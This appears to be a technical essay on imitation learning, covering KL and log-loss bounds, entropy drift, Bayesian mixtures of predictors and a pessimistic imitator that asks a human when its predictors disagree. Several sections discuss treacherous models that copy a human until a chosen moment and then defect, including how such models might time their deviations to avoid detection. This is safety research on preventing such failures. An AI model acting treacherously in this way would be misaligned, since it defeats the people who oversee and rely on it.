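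*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* calls the factor of T an artifact of the metric, which is fair if the aim is to minimize KL. But someone who wants the imitator to depart from the clerk as rarely as possible is worse off when training selects network B.

A constant factor can also give a weak bound, because it multiplies the best candidate's error. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* acknowledges that this error typically grows with the length T, since a longer sequence is harder to match. At 0.001 nats per step and 10,000 steps, a factor of 1 still leaves 10 nats. The Hellinger bound is no more useful at this length. With W = 10, its factor is about 23,000, so the closest network would need a squared Hellinger distance below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to keep this part of the bound under 0.01. Neither theory gives a useful guarantee for a long trajectory unless the best network is already extremely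 accurate over the whole of it.

### Why log loss does not reveal the divergence

A designer might hope to measure the best network's error and skip the theory. The obvious measurement is log loss on fresh human data. But the KL is only the excess over a perfect predictor's log loss, which is called the human's entropy:

expected log loss = human entropy + KL(P‖Q).

Nobody knows the entropy of human text, because computing it would require the true probability of each word, and people rarely face exactly the same history twice.

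Suppose a network's log loss averages 2.500 nats per token on documents of 1,000 tokens. The KL is 1 nat per document if human entropy is 2.499 nats per token, and 100 nats if it is 2.4. To confirm a KL of 0.01 nats per document, a reviewer would have to know human entropy to within 0.00001 nats per token.

Log loss can still rank networks, because the unknown entropy cancels when we subtract one log loss from another. It can also show that a network is bad. If a second network reaches 2.45 nats on the same documents, human entropy is at most 2.45, so the first network's KL is at least 50 nats per document. Better networks can keep raising this lower limit, but they never give an upper limit below the first network's log loss.

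Chen and colleagues note that the KL cannot be estimated in general, but there are two exceptions. If the human is deterministic, her entropy is zero and the log loss equals the KL. If the demonstrator is another network, its probabilities are available, so a designer can estimate the KL by averaging log(P/Q) over its outputs. Chen and colleagues also point out this second exception.

### Entropy drift in generated text

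We can test whether the imitator's distribution Q differs from the human's distribution P without knowing the human's entropy. The test compares two averages of −log Q(x). The average over human trajectories is the log loss, and the average over the imitator's own rollouts is the imitator's entropy. If P and Q are the same, the two averages must agree, so a gap between them proves that P and Q differ. Different distributions can also give the same average, so the lack of a gap doesn't prove that P and Q are the same.

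Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, ran this test on 19 base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families and ranged from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens written by a human. The test used 5,000 examples of up to 1,024 tokens for each model and dataset.

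Log loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly over the course of a passage, while entropy per token in the models' own text kept rising. Log loss is only an upper bound on human entropy, so the flat curve does not strictly prove that human entropy is steady, though earlier studies found that it is. The gap between the two curves is stronger evidence, and it widened with length, as expected if errors accumulate.

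Larger models did little better on text. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law relating the gap to model size and found exponents of around −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code. With these exponents, making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by about 11 per cent on text and about half on code. Newer model families improved somewhat faster with size than older ones, perhaps because their training data had changed. All these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exponents may not hold for later systems.

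Cao and colleagues use a toy model to explain the slow improvement. In it, a generator derails after producing a token that appeared only once in training. If word frequencies fall in proportion to 1/rank^α, the chance of derailing at each step scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training examples. When α is close to 1, as it is for ordinary text, this chance barely shrinks as m grows, because a larger dataset always brings in new rare words. For code, α was about 1.5, which gives a predicted exponent of −0.33, close to the measured one. The fit is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets. The toy model also attributes the drift to limited data, and the experiments cannot separate that cause from misspecification.

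Theory permits drift even in very accurate models. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, quote a bound from Braverman and colleagues (2020) for a model whose KL is at most ε per step, with a vocabulary of M tokens:

|log loss − entropy| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) · (T log M + log(1/ε)).

This bound is essentially Pinsker's inequality multiplied by the largest value that −log Q can take. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a thousand steps and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it allows a gap of 485 nats, or almost half a nat per token, although the total KL is only 0.001. The bound is a worst-case limit, so it does not imply that real models drift this much.

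Practitioners keep long outputs coherent by sampling less randomly or by instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. In the experiments, both methods reduced entropy, and in the largest models instruction tuning pushed it below the log loss. But both methods also raised the log loss on human text, and therefore the KL from the human. Log loss measured on the base model does not describe the tuned system that people use.

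### Coverage and its blind spot

A few trajectories with very large ratios P(x)/Q(x) can make the KL large even if the model does well on the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore look at the tail of the distribution. Their coverage profile is the probability that a trajectory produced by the human has a ratio of at least M, where M is now a number of samples. This is the share of human trajectories that the model makes at least M times too rare, so a low value is good. The coverage profile matters when a user draws about M answers and keeps the best, because the model then has to produce a good answer only once in M attempts.

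If a model assigns zero probability to something the human does once in 10,000 trajectories, its KL is infinite, but this adds only 0.0001 to its coverage profile.

Chen and colleagues observed a milder version of this in small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. Across three trajectory lengths, the final KL grew in proportion to length, while the coverage profile did not depend on length. In another experiment, the KL kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success when a user could draw many samples. These models learned a synthetic task from scratch, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

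KL limits the coverage profile only weakly. The share of under-covered trajectories is at most KL/(log M − 1), so with a KL of 10 nats, as much as 78 per cent of the human's trajectories could be a million times too rare in the model. Chen and colleagues prove a much better bound for the network with the lowest log loss, with no explicit dependence on T, but their main theorem assumes realizability. Under misspecification, the best candidate's KL can enter the bound again. Chen and colleagues avoid this with tournaments, which compare candidates directly and have a guarantee that depends on the best candidate's coverage instead of its KL.

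For a mixture, a similar guarantee follows from Q(x) ≥ Pᵢ(x)/N. If predictor i underestimates the probability of only 1 per cent of human trajectories by more than a factor of M, the mixture underestimates the probability of at most 1 per cent of them by more than a factor of MN. This holds whether or not any predictor equals the human.

But coverage measures only how much of the human's behavior the model misses, not what the model adds. Suppose an imitator copies the human perfectly in half of its rollouts and causes a disaster that she never would in the other half. It gives every trajectory she can produce exactly half the probability she does, so its coverage is perfect for any threshold above 2. A user who draws several answers and checks them before acting can discard the disasters, but an imitator acting alone carries out whatever it draws first.

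## Why a log N bound still permits rare catastrophic actions

The imitator can be almost certain to do something the human would never do, even when one of the N predictors is exactly the human's policy and every other assumption behind the log N bound holds.

### A limit on the expected number

Let qₜ be the total probability that the mixture gives, at step t, to catastrophic actions that the human never takes. The actions she does take share at most the remaining 1 − qₜ, so the KL at that step is at least −log(1 − qₜ), which is at least qₜ. By the chain rule, the expected one-step KLs sum to at most log N. Therefore

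E_P [ Σₜ qₜ ] ≤ E_P [ Σₜ −log(1 − qₜ) ] ≤ log N.

To see what this sum counts, suppose the human keeps working, and before each of her actions a designer draws an action from the mixture and records it without carrying it out. With a thousand predictors, the expected number of catastrophic actions on the designer's list is at most 6.9, even if she works forever. If she is deterministic, Σₜ qₜ stays below 6.9 on every history. If she acts at random, the sum can exceed 6.9 on some histories, but by Markov's inequality it stays below log(1000/0.05) = 9.9 with probability at least 95 per cent.

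This guarantee is strong if the worst the clerk's software can do is misfile an invoice, since seven expected misfilings in a lifetime is very few. But it is poor if a single error can ruin the company, because the bound allows several. The table shows how many risky steps fit within the 6.9 nats.

| Probability of catastrophe at each risky step | Cost per step in nats | Number of such steps allowed | Expected catastrophes on the list |
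|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 6,904 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 687 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.908 | 1 | 1.0 |

If an imitator gives a catastrophic action a 50 per cent chance, this adds 0.69 nats to its log loss when the human does something else. That is less than a third of the average loss on a single token for a language model with a log loss of 2.5 nats per token.

### A thousand predictors, one of them the clerk

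One family of 1,000 predictors reaches the full log N bound. The clerk handles 999 payment requests and never empties the company's account. One predictor is her exact policy. Each of the others matches her policy on all but one request, where it assigns probability 1 to her emptying the account. That request is different for each predictor.

Before request k, the clerk has already proved k − 1 predictors wrong, and their weights are zero. The remaining N − k + 1 have given identical probabilities to everything she did, so they have equal weights. Exactly one of them predicts that she will empty the account now, so the mixture gives that action probability

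qₖ = 1/(N − k + 1).

It gives the rest, (N − k)/(N − k + 1), to what she might really do. Multiplying these fractions over all 999 requests gives

(999/1000) · (998/999) · … · (1/2) = 1/1000.

The mixture's excess log loss is therefore exactly log 1000, so the regret bound holds with equality. The qₖ add up to 1/1000 + 1/999 + … + 1/2, about 6.49.

An imitator acting alone leaves the account untouched only if it draws one of the clerk's own actions every time. The probability of that is the same product, 1/1000, so the imitator empties the account with probability 1 − 1/N = 99.9 per cent. This is the highest probability that a KL of log N allows for an event the human never causes.

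| Requests handled | Probability of emptying the account at the latest request, if the clerk has acted so far | Excess log loss so far, in nats | Probability that an imitator acting alone has emptied the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 501 | 0.2% | 0.695 | 50.1% |
| 901 | 1% | 2.31 | 90.1% |
| 991 | 10% | 4.71 | 99.1% |
| 999 | 50% | 6.91 | 99.9% |

Halfway through, the total excess is still only 0.7 nats, but an imitator acting alone would more often than not have emptied the account by then. The mixture's predictions also get worse with experience, because each time the clerk's behavior rules out a bad predictor, its weight passes to the remaining predictors, including those that will err later.

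Cohen and colleagues describe this class of models as an extreme case in their paper on online imitation. Many models of similar weight almost agree with the truth, but one disagrees at the first step, another at the second, and so on. A demonstration changes the models' relative weights only when their predictions for it differ, so each observation removes just one model and the weight of the true one rises very slowly. In the clerk's case, it goes from 0.001 to 0.002 over the first 500 requests. If each request instead ruled out half of the remaining predictors, about ten requests would single out the true one.

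An imitator that follows only the predictor with the highest weight can do even worse. Cohen and colleagues note that error bounds for such a method tend to grow in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true predictor's starting weight, while bounds for the full mixture grow with log(1/w). If the bad predictors start with slightly more weight than the clerk's policy, and those that err earlier start with slightly more than those that err later, the leading predictor is always the one about to err. The designer's list would then contain 999 catastrophes instead of an expected 6.49, and an imitator acting alone would empty the account at the first request.

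### Acting on a mixture means picking one predictor

We can get the 99.9 per cent without multiplying any fractions, because an updating mixture acts like an imitator that draws one predictor by weight at the start and follows it to the end. For any event E,

Q(E) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(E).

Of the thousand predictors that the imitator might draw, 999 empty the account at some point. A single bad predictor has little effect on the mixture's predictions at most steps, because hundreds of others predict something different. But when the mixture acts, each rollout follows only one predictor, so the others can't offset its errors.

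This also explains why a rollout contains at most one catastrophe here, while the designer's list contains 6.49 on average. If the imitator empties the account at request 300, Bayes' rule gives all the weight to the one predictor that predicted this, and that predictor agrees with the clerk from then on. On the designer's list, the clerk's correct action after each error eliminates only the predictor that made it, so the remaining predictors can still err later.

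If the weights are frozen, each request gets a new draw. The expected number of catastrophes per rollout is still 0.999, but some rollouts contain several and 37 per cent contain none. In this example, freezing the weights lowers the KL from 6.9 nats to 1.0, so updating is not always safer.

The formula for Q(E) does not depend on when the predictors err, if the rollout lasts long enough. If all 999 bad predictors first erred on the same request, the mixture would predict perfectly until that request and then give the catastrophe a probability of 99.9 per cent. The excess log loss would again be log 1000, and a rollout would again have a 99.9 per cent chance of catastrophe.

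Always taking the mixture's most probable action would help when the errors are spread out, because the clerk's action is more probable than the error at every request except the last, where the two are tied. It would fail completely when the errors coincide. It would also stop the imitator from copying a clerk whose own choices vary.

### An error that comes late

A single bad predictor can make a catastrophic action likely without violating the bound. Suppose the clerk's policy has weight 1/2, and the other half goes to a predictor that matches her until request one billion, where it assigns probability 1 to her emptying the account. As with the new tax law, the whole excess log loss of log 2 comes at that one request, which averages to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per request. An imitator still acting alone at that request empties the account with probability 1/2.

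*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a mixture over all computer programs automatically contains such a predictor, though nobody would include one deliberately. For every program that models the human, there is a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then follows a different policy. The twin needs extra code to recognize the event and specify the new policy. If that code takes 20 bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Until the event occurs, the two programs make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged however much data comes in.

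More data rules out some triggers, since an event that has already happened can no longer trigger a twin. The remaining events take longer to describe and their twins have less weight, but this effect grows extremely slowly. The paper proves that the length of the shortest description of an event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Its practical analogy is self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even after enormous amounts of driving data have been collected.

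The paper mainly considers a reinforcement learning agent, a system trained to maximize a reward, with a penalty for diverging from a Bayesian imitator. Small weights are more dangerous with such an agent than with an imitator that only samples its actions. The imitator follows a twin with a millionth of the weight about once in a million rollouts. If the twin's policy earns a high reward, the agent can choose it every time for a penalty of only 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the imitator, the trained agent exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviors. The paper describes the results as bad but not catastrophic.

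### A context missing from the demonstrations

Over n repeated episodes, the bound shrinks to log N / n, but a similar problem remains. Suppose that in one episode in ten million, a payment request arrives while the company is restoring its ledger from a backup. The mixture contains the clerk's policy and one other predictor, each with weight 1/2. The two agree except in this context, where the other predictor predicts that she will empty the account.

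There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of a million demonstrations included the context. In that case the weights are still one half each. The company then runs the imitator for a billion episodes, starting each with those weights. About 100 episodes contain the context, and the imitator empties the account in about 50 of them.

All the theorems still hold. With two predictors and a million demonstrations, the expected KL is at most log 2 / 10⁶, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats per episode, which allows roughly 690 catastrophes over a billion episodes. If the imitator carried its weights from one deployed episode to the next, the average would still be 50, but its first action in the context would determine all later ones, so it would cause either about 100 catastrophes or none, with equal probability.

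The average number of catastrophes is highest when a context occurs in about one in n episodes, here one in a million, because more common contexts usually appear in the demonstrations and rarer ones seldom come up in deployment. A context this rare has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the demonstrations, and if it is absent, a billion deployed episodes lead to 500 catastrophes. The average is 184 once we include the cases where a demonstration reveals the error. With ten times as many demonstrations, the highest average for any frequency falls to 18.

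The expected number of catastrophes therefore depends on the ratio of deployed episodes to demonstrations. If the company ran the imitator only as often as the clerk had demonstrated the task, a single bad predictor of this kind would cause at most about 0.18 catastrophes on average. Software rarely stays within that limit, because people usually automate a task to perform it far more often than it has been demonstrated.

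### What the mixture omits and what it adds

The inequality Q(x) ≥ P(x)/N limits how much of the human's behavior the mixture can leave out. If the clerk freezes all payments in 1 per cent of trajectories because she suspects fraud, a mixture of a thousand predictors does so in at least 0.001 per cent. There is no matching upper bound of the form Q(x) ≤ C · P(x), with C constant, so the mixture can give positive probability to things the human never does.

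A log N bound permits rare catastrophic actions because the regret proof keeps one predictor's term and drops the other N − 1. This is harmless for prediction, since the dropped terms can only raise the probability of what the human did. But when the imitator acts, each dropped term is a policy it may follow. In the example of the thousand predictors, the mixture gives each complete trajectory of the clerk exactly a thousandth of its true probability and puts the other 99.9 per cent of its probability on trajectories in which the account is empty.

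*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* gives an example in which a human never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it with probability 0.005. The forward KL is 0.00501 nats, while the reverse KL is infinite. A third system that copied the imitator exactly would have zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the human. The paper concludes that Bayesian imitation reliably keeps only the forward KL small, so a system can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the human.

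To limit the risk of catastrophe that the mixture adds, a designer must either assume something about the other N − 1 predictors or have the imitator act differently, such as by asking the human when the predictors disagree. The simplest assumption is that the predictors that cause catastrophes have very little total weight.

### How much weight would such predictors carry?

Whether that assumption is reasonable has been disputed since February 2021, when Michael Cohen presented the online imitation paper on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with a case in which one of N hypotheses about a human is correct and the others are bad. The bad hypotheses may produce a catastrophe at any one of N decisions, and nobody knows which. Both men were mainly thinking of treacherous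 models, which can predict the human correctly but depart from her at a chosen moment to serve their own aims.

Cohen called the situation "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world, because wrong models normally disagree about ordinary things. If the first observation were a whole paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth to have predicted something else. While this continues, the truth's weight grows exponentially. He was not convinced that this phase ever ends, but if it does, only models capable of predicting correctly remain at the top, and the truth's weight then depends on its ratio to the weight of the treacherous models.

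Cohen also expected many treacherous models to err at the same time, because some moments offer much more influence than others. One disagreement would then expose many of them. Christiano answered that a competent model would avoid moments when it was likely to be caught, so the errors would spread out. Cohen replied that no single model gains from spreading them out, since the benefit goes to the other models.

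The timing of the treachery determines how often an imitator that asks for help has to ask, but it doesn't change the probability of an eventual catastrophe if the imitator acts alone and keeps running. If the treacherous models together have r times the weight of the correct model, and no other model has any weight, that probability is r/(1 + r).

The two estimated r very differently. Christiano supposed the models were a trillion bits long. He would not be surprised if specifying the intended model took 100 more bits than specifying an effective treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. But each extra bit halves a model's weight, so r would be at least 2¹⁰⁰, and an imitator acting alone would stay safe about once in 10³⁰ rollouts. Later in the thread, he gave "significant probability" to a ratio that large or larger.

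Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to compute what the human would do and also decide when to deviate. Removing the second part should leave a simpler program that still predicts correctly. Christiano objected that part of a program can be longer than the whole when written out separately. A short program might work out a compressed description of a human and then run it, whereas describing the human directly would take more bits. Cohen's argument would then work only if the intended model used the same shortcut. Christiano thought the main question was whether it would, and said that if so, we could use the shortest model and would need no further solution.

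Even if Cohen is right that the intended model is shorter, r may not be small enough. An imitator acting alone has less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe only if the treacherous models together weigh less than a millionth as much as the correct one. A single program 20 bits longer than the correct one has about that weight, and there may be many such programs.

### Simulated civilizations

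Christiano expects short treacherous programs because a short program can describe the physics of a whole universe, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. He describes the scenario in the discussion of a second post, Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). The beings work out that someone elsewhere may be predicting data with a mixture of short programs, one of which is their own universe. They spend a tiny share of their resources on making that program output a copy of the data, and falsify the copy at a decisive moment.

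According to Christiano, such a program could be shorter than the honest one. The honest program needs many bits to specify where in the physics to find the recorded data, for instance in the magnetization of one piece of a moving hard drive. The beings could write their copy somewhere simpler to specify, such as in the highest-energy events in their universe.

Cohen objected that the beings cannot observe which feature of their universe the program outputs. They have to guess, and however intelligent they are, their average accuracy is limited by the prior probabilities of the possible output rules. The beings in the story also gamble at several points where sensible agents would not, and Cohen counted each gamble as extra bits. Christiano replied that they could ignore the rules they cannot influence and write to many of the others at once.

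Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, add a competing explanation of the data. The beings must choose which data to copy, presumably by sampling from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A program could sample from the same distribution without simulating any beings. Cohen and Hutter argue that this program is much shorter, so a predictor that prefers short programs should favor it. They also point out that the beings need as many bits to locate the data as anyone else does. They report that Christiano considers his argument possibly, but not probably, correct for the advanced systems people will actually build.

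The question is still open. In April 2025, Cole Wyeth, who had written a rebuttal of Christiano's argument, partly reversed his position in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. He quotes a reply from Wei Dai, who imagines a hostile civilization running a trillion physical reconstructions of the predictor's world, each with hidden machinery for influencing crucial events. Dai argues that each reconstruction carries about as much weight as the real world, so together they would far outweigh it. A reader of Wyeth's post remained unconvinced because nobody had formalized the counterexample, and it could fail in several ways when someone does. The reader also noted that nobody can run the ideal mixture over all programs, and that the argument may or may not apply to an approximation.

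### Trained networks

Cohen and Hutter also give a general argument that does not depend on program lengths. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let it die out if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from any human, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good copy. This is a reason to expect safety in situations the training data covers. But in the examples with the clerk, the bad predictors are indistinguishable from her until they err, and the imitator's low log loss does not rule them out. The general argument therefore also needs an account of how the imitator behaves on histories the data does not cover.

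For neural networks, Cohen and Hutter supply part of such an account. They consider a network containing a goal-directed component that lets the network imitate humans during training so that the component can pursue its own goals later. They argue that nothing in the training data would teach the component that its outputs affect its future parameters or the outside world. They also argue that training would gradually eliminate the component. Its only useful function is to approve the imitating part's output, which a constant could do just as well, so training should repurpose its parameters for something more useful. They say this second argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and is harder to make when different parts share parameters.

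These arguments make a scheming network less likely, but a network can make an error in a rare context without scheming. The predictor that went wrong during the ledger restoration could be a network that had never been trained on one and extrapolated badly. Training many networks may not help much, because networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, as Evan Hubinger noted in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If 999 of a thousand networks make the same mistake in an untested context, the mixture will make it 99.9 per cent of the time, even if the thousandth network is a perfect copy of the clerk.

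## Guarantees that keep rare actions rare, and what they cost

Keeping rare disasters rare requires limiting what the imitator adds to the human's behavior. A cap on the ratio Q(x)/P(x) sets such a limit, and a bound on the reverse KL sets a much weaker one.

### A cap on the ratio

Suppose that Q(x) ≤ C · P(x) for every trajectory x, with C constant. Summing over the trajectories in an event E gives

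Q(E) ≤ C · P(E).

If the human never causes E, neither does the imitator. If she causes it once in a billion trajectories and C is 2, the imitator causes it at most twice in a billion.

The cap is hard to meet over long trajectories because one-step ratios multiply. If the imitator gives each action at most 1 + η times the human's probability, C can be as large as (1 + η)ᵀ. Keeping C below 2 over 10,000 steps requires η to be about 0.00007 or less. The one-step limit must hold for every action after every history the imitator can reach, including actions the human almost never takes.

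### A bound on the reverse KL

The reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), is the average of log(Q/P) under Q, so if Q/P is at most C for every trajectory, the reverse KL is at most log C. The converse fails because a few trajectories can have very large ratios while the average stays small.

To bound the probability of an event, let q = Q(E), p = P(E) and ε = KL(Q‖P). Reducing each trajectory to whether E occurred cannot increase the KL, so d(q‖p) ≤ ε. Expanding the left side gives

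d(q‖p) = q log(1/p) + (1 − q) log(1/(1 − p)) − h(q),

where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The middle term is never negative and h(q) is at most log 2, so q log(1/p) − log 2 ≤ ε, or

Q(E) ≤ (ε + log 2) / log(1/P(E)).

For P(E) = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 1, this bound is 1.693/20.72, or about 0.08. Solving d(q‖p) = ε numerically gives the exact limit, 0.059. An imitator reaches this limit by causing E in 5.9 per cent of its rollouts and copying the human in the rest. Each rollout in E has a log ratio of 17.9 nats, but these rollouts are rare enough that the average over all rollouts is only 1 nat.

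The table compares the exact limits on Q(E). A ratio cap of C = e is the natural comparison because it implies a reverse KL of at most 1.

| P(E) | Ratio at most e | Reverse KL of 1 | Forward KL of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.632 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.059 | 0.632 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 0.635 |

If the reverse KL is finite, the imitator never does anything the human never does. The bound is much weaker for actions the human almost never takes, because it depends on her probability only through its logarithm. If her probability of an action falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the upper limit on the imitator's probability falls only from 9.5 to 5.9 per cent.

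A smaller reverse KL lowers the limit on the imitator's probability of a rare action E. If the reverse KL is at most ε = 0.01 and the human's probability is P(E) = 10⁻⁹, the exact limit is 0.0008, compared with 0.00995 for the same bound on forward KL. But to guarantee that the imitator at most doubles the human's rate, the reverse KL must be below about 0.39 · P(E), which is almost as strict as the 0.31 · P(E) required for forward KL.

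### What a human can supply

Log loss needs only the actions that the human took. The reverse KL is

KL(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) log Q(x) − Σₓ Q(x) log P(x),

and the second sum needs her probability for each action that the imitator draws. People generally don't know these probabilities. In a toy example from Cohen and colleagues, the demonstrator recommends restaurants by intuition and could not write down the probabilities behind her choices. A designer could estimate them by presenting the same history to her many times, but an action she takes once in a billion times would require billions of answers. No finite number of answers can distinguish "once in a billion" from "never" with certainty, and that difference can decide whether the reverse KL is finite.

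In distillation, a student network learns to copy a teacher network, which can report its probabilities. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, work out how many episodes the student needs to reach a low reverse KL. They vary whether the teacher or the student generates the training trajectories, and whether the teacher reveals its probabilities for all actions at each step or only for the action taken. The student is chosen from N candidate policies, which need not include the teacher's.

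If the teacher reveals all its probabilities, both sources of trajectories give the same guarantee. After n episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

KL(Q‖P) ≲ B · [ minᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P) + log(N/δ) / n ],

where P is the teacher's trajectory law and Pᵢ is that of candidate i. B limits how unevenly the divergence is spread. If K is the sum of the one-step reverse KLs along a candidate's own trajectory, the average of K² must be at most B times the average of K. B can grow with the number of steps, so the bound may still depend on T.

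Suppose the teacher reveals only the probability it assigns to the action taken. The teacher's own actions show what it prefers, but when the student acts, the teacher rates only the student's choice and may never reveal the action it would prefer. Liu and colleagues prove that learning from the student's trajectories can take many more episodes than learning from the teacher's. With a thousand candidates and at least a thousand possible actions, the factor is of order 100.

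Learning from a human's recordings resembles the second case, where the teacher acts. Liu and colleagues handle that case with the ρ-estimator that Rohatgi and colleagues analyzed. Recorded human actions would be enough for this estimator, because it compares the probabilities that the candidates assign to the demonstrated trajectories. But the guarantee assumes a ratio cap, Pᵢ(x) ≤ C · P(x) for every candidate and every possible trajectory, and log C replaces B. A designer who could establish this cap would know even before training that every candidate satisfies Q(E) ≤ C · P(E). In the example of the thousand predictors, 999 violate the cap for every finite C.

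Liu and colleagues show that the condition on B is not enough without the cap. No method that learns from the teacher's trajectories and its probabilities for the actions taken can then guarantee that the reverse KL shrinks to zero, even if one candidate is exactly the teacher. For example, suppose a candidate copies the human except that it empties the account in one episode in a million. A million demonstrations in which the account is never emptied provide only about 1 nat of evidence against this candidate. But its reverse KL grows without limit as the human's probability of emptying the account approaches zero.

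Training can select a bad student even with access to all the teacher's probabilities. Common methods score every candidate student on trajectories that earlier students generated. Liu and colleagues construct a case with two candidates, one good and one bad. The good candidate would do badly in one state, which it almost never enters but the bad candidate enters often. If training starts with the bad candidate, that candidate keeps scoring better. Their correction gives less weight to histories that the candidate being scored would rarely reach.

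### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues obtain a ratio cap from a human who supplies only actions, but she has to remain available to answer questions. Their imitator does the following at each step:

1. It ranks the predictors by weight. It keeps a predictor if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that predictor and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses the threshold α, and at most 1/α predictors can pass.
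2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept predictor gives. It takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the human, who then chooses the action herself.

Suppose the clerk's three predictors have weights of 0.521, 0.440 and 0.039 and give approval probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. With α = 0.1, the imitator drops the third predictor. It approves with probability 0.6, refers with probability 0.1 and asks the clerk with probability 0.3. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three, approves with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.7.

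As long as the human's policy is among the kept predictors, the imitator takes each action on its own initiative with probability at most p(a | h). Asking her adds θ · p(a | h). Therefore

q(a | h) ≤ (1 + θ) · p(a | h).

In the example with α = 0.1, if the clerk's true approval probability is 0.6, the total approval probability is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, or 1.3 times hers. An action she would never take has a total probability of zero. Over a trajectory, the ratio of the total probability to hers is at most the product of the factors 1 + θₜ, which is at most exp(Σθₜ). The less often the kept predictors disagree, the closer this bound is to 1.

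### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the human's policy is one of the predictors, with starting weight w. The imitator may nevertheless drop that policy if her random choices happen to favor others. Theorem 2 states that it never does so with probability at least

1 − α/w.

Each time the human acts, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse of her policy's weight by the mixture's probability for that action divided by her own. Averaged over her choices, that factor is at most 1, so the inverse weight does not increase in expectation. It starts at 1/w, where w is her policy's initial weight. By a version of Markov's inequality for such processes, the probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. As long as it does not, her policy has weight at least α and the imitator keeps it. If she is deterministic, her policy's weight never falls, so the imitator always keeps it for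 any α up to w.

Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks. With |A| possible actions,

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ s, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

In ordinary prediction, where the predictor sees every action, the sum of the squared leftover probabilities is bounded. The imitator learns only when it asks, which happens with probability θₜ, so the bound applies to the sum of the cubes instead. The imitator can keep asking forever, but it asks less often over time.

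The last two theorems also require a fair environment, as defined earlier. Theorem 4 bounds the reverse KL over T steps. If both laws are conditional on the imitator never dropping the human's policy, then

KL(Q‖P) ≤ s^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).

The average per step tends to zero, but the total bound keeps growing. In the discussion of Cohen's 2021 post, Christiano asked how much data would reduce the divergence between trajectories to a chosen level. Cohen replied that no amount of data makes his bound approach zero.

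Theorem 5 concerns single events. Let Q* be the probability that E occurs within T steps and that the imitator never drops the human's policy. Then

Q* ≤ T²s / [ log( T²s / (27 P(E)) ) − 3 log log( 1 + T^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3 P(E)^(1/3)) ) ]³.

An inequality from the proof is easier to read:

Q* ≤ P(E) · exp( (T²s/Q*)^(1/3) ).

The exponential comes from the product of the factors 1 + θₜ. Q* appears inside it because a bad event might occur mainly on trajectories where the imitator asks far more often than usual. The less likely the event, the further above average the imitator's rate of asking can be on these trajectories.

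### Putting numbers in

If there are two actions, with w = 10⁻³ and α = 10⁻⁵, the imitator keeps the human's policy forever with probability at least 99 per cent, and s is 4.8 × 10¹⁹. So the expected number of questions in T steps is at most 3.6 million times T^(2/3). An imitator that asked at every step would ask T questions, and the bound falls below T only after about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps.

For a single step, Theorem 5 gives a bound below 1 only if P(E) is less than exp(−s^(1/3)), which is about 10^(−1,580,000). Since θ is at most 1, the one-step inequality implies Q* ≤ 2 · P(E) for one step and Q* ≤ 2ᵀ · P(E) for T steps. With these parameters, this bound is tighter than Theorem 5's until T reaches roughly 10²⁰. But it is still useless for a thousand steps if the kept predictors disagree at every step, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹.

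The chance of dropping the human's policy must be added to Q*. At α = 10⁻⁵ it could be as high as 1 per cent, which is far too much when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Lowering that maximum to one in a million requires α = 10⁻⁹, which multiplies the limit on the number of questions by 10,000.

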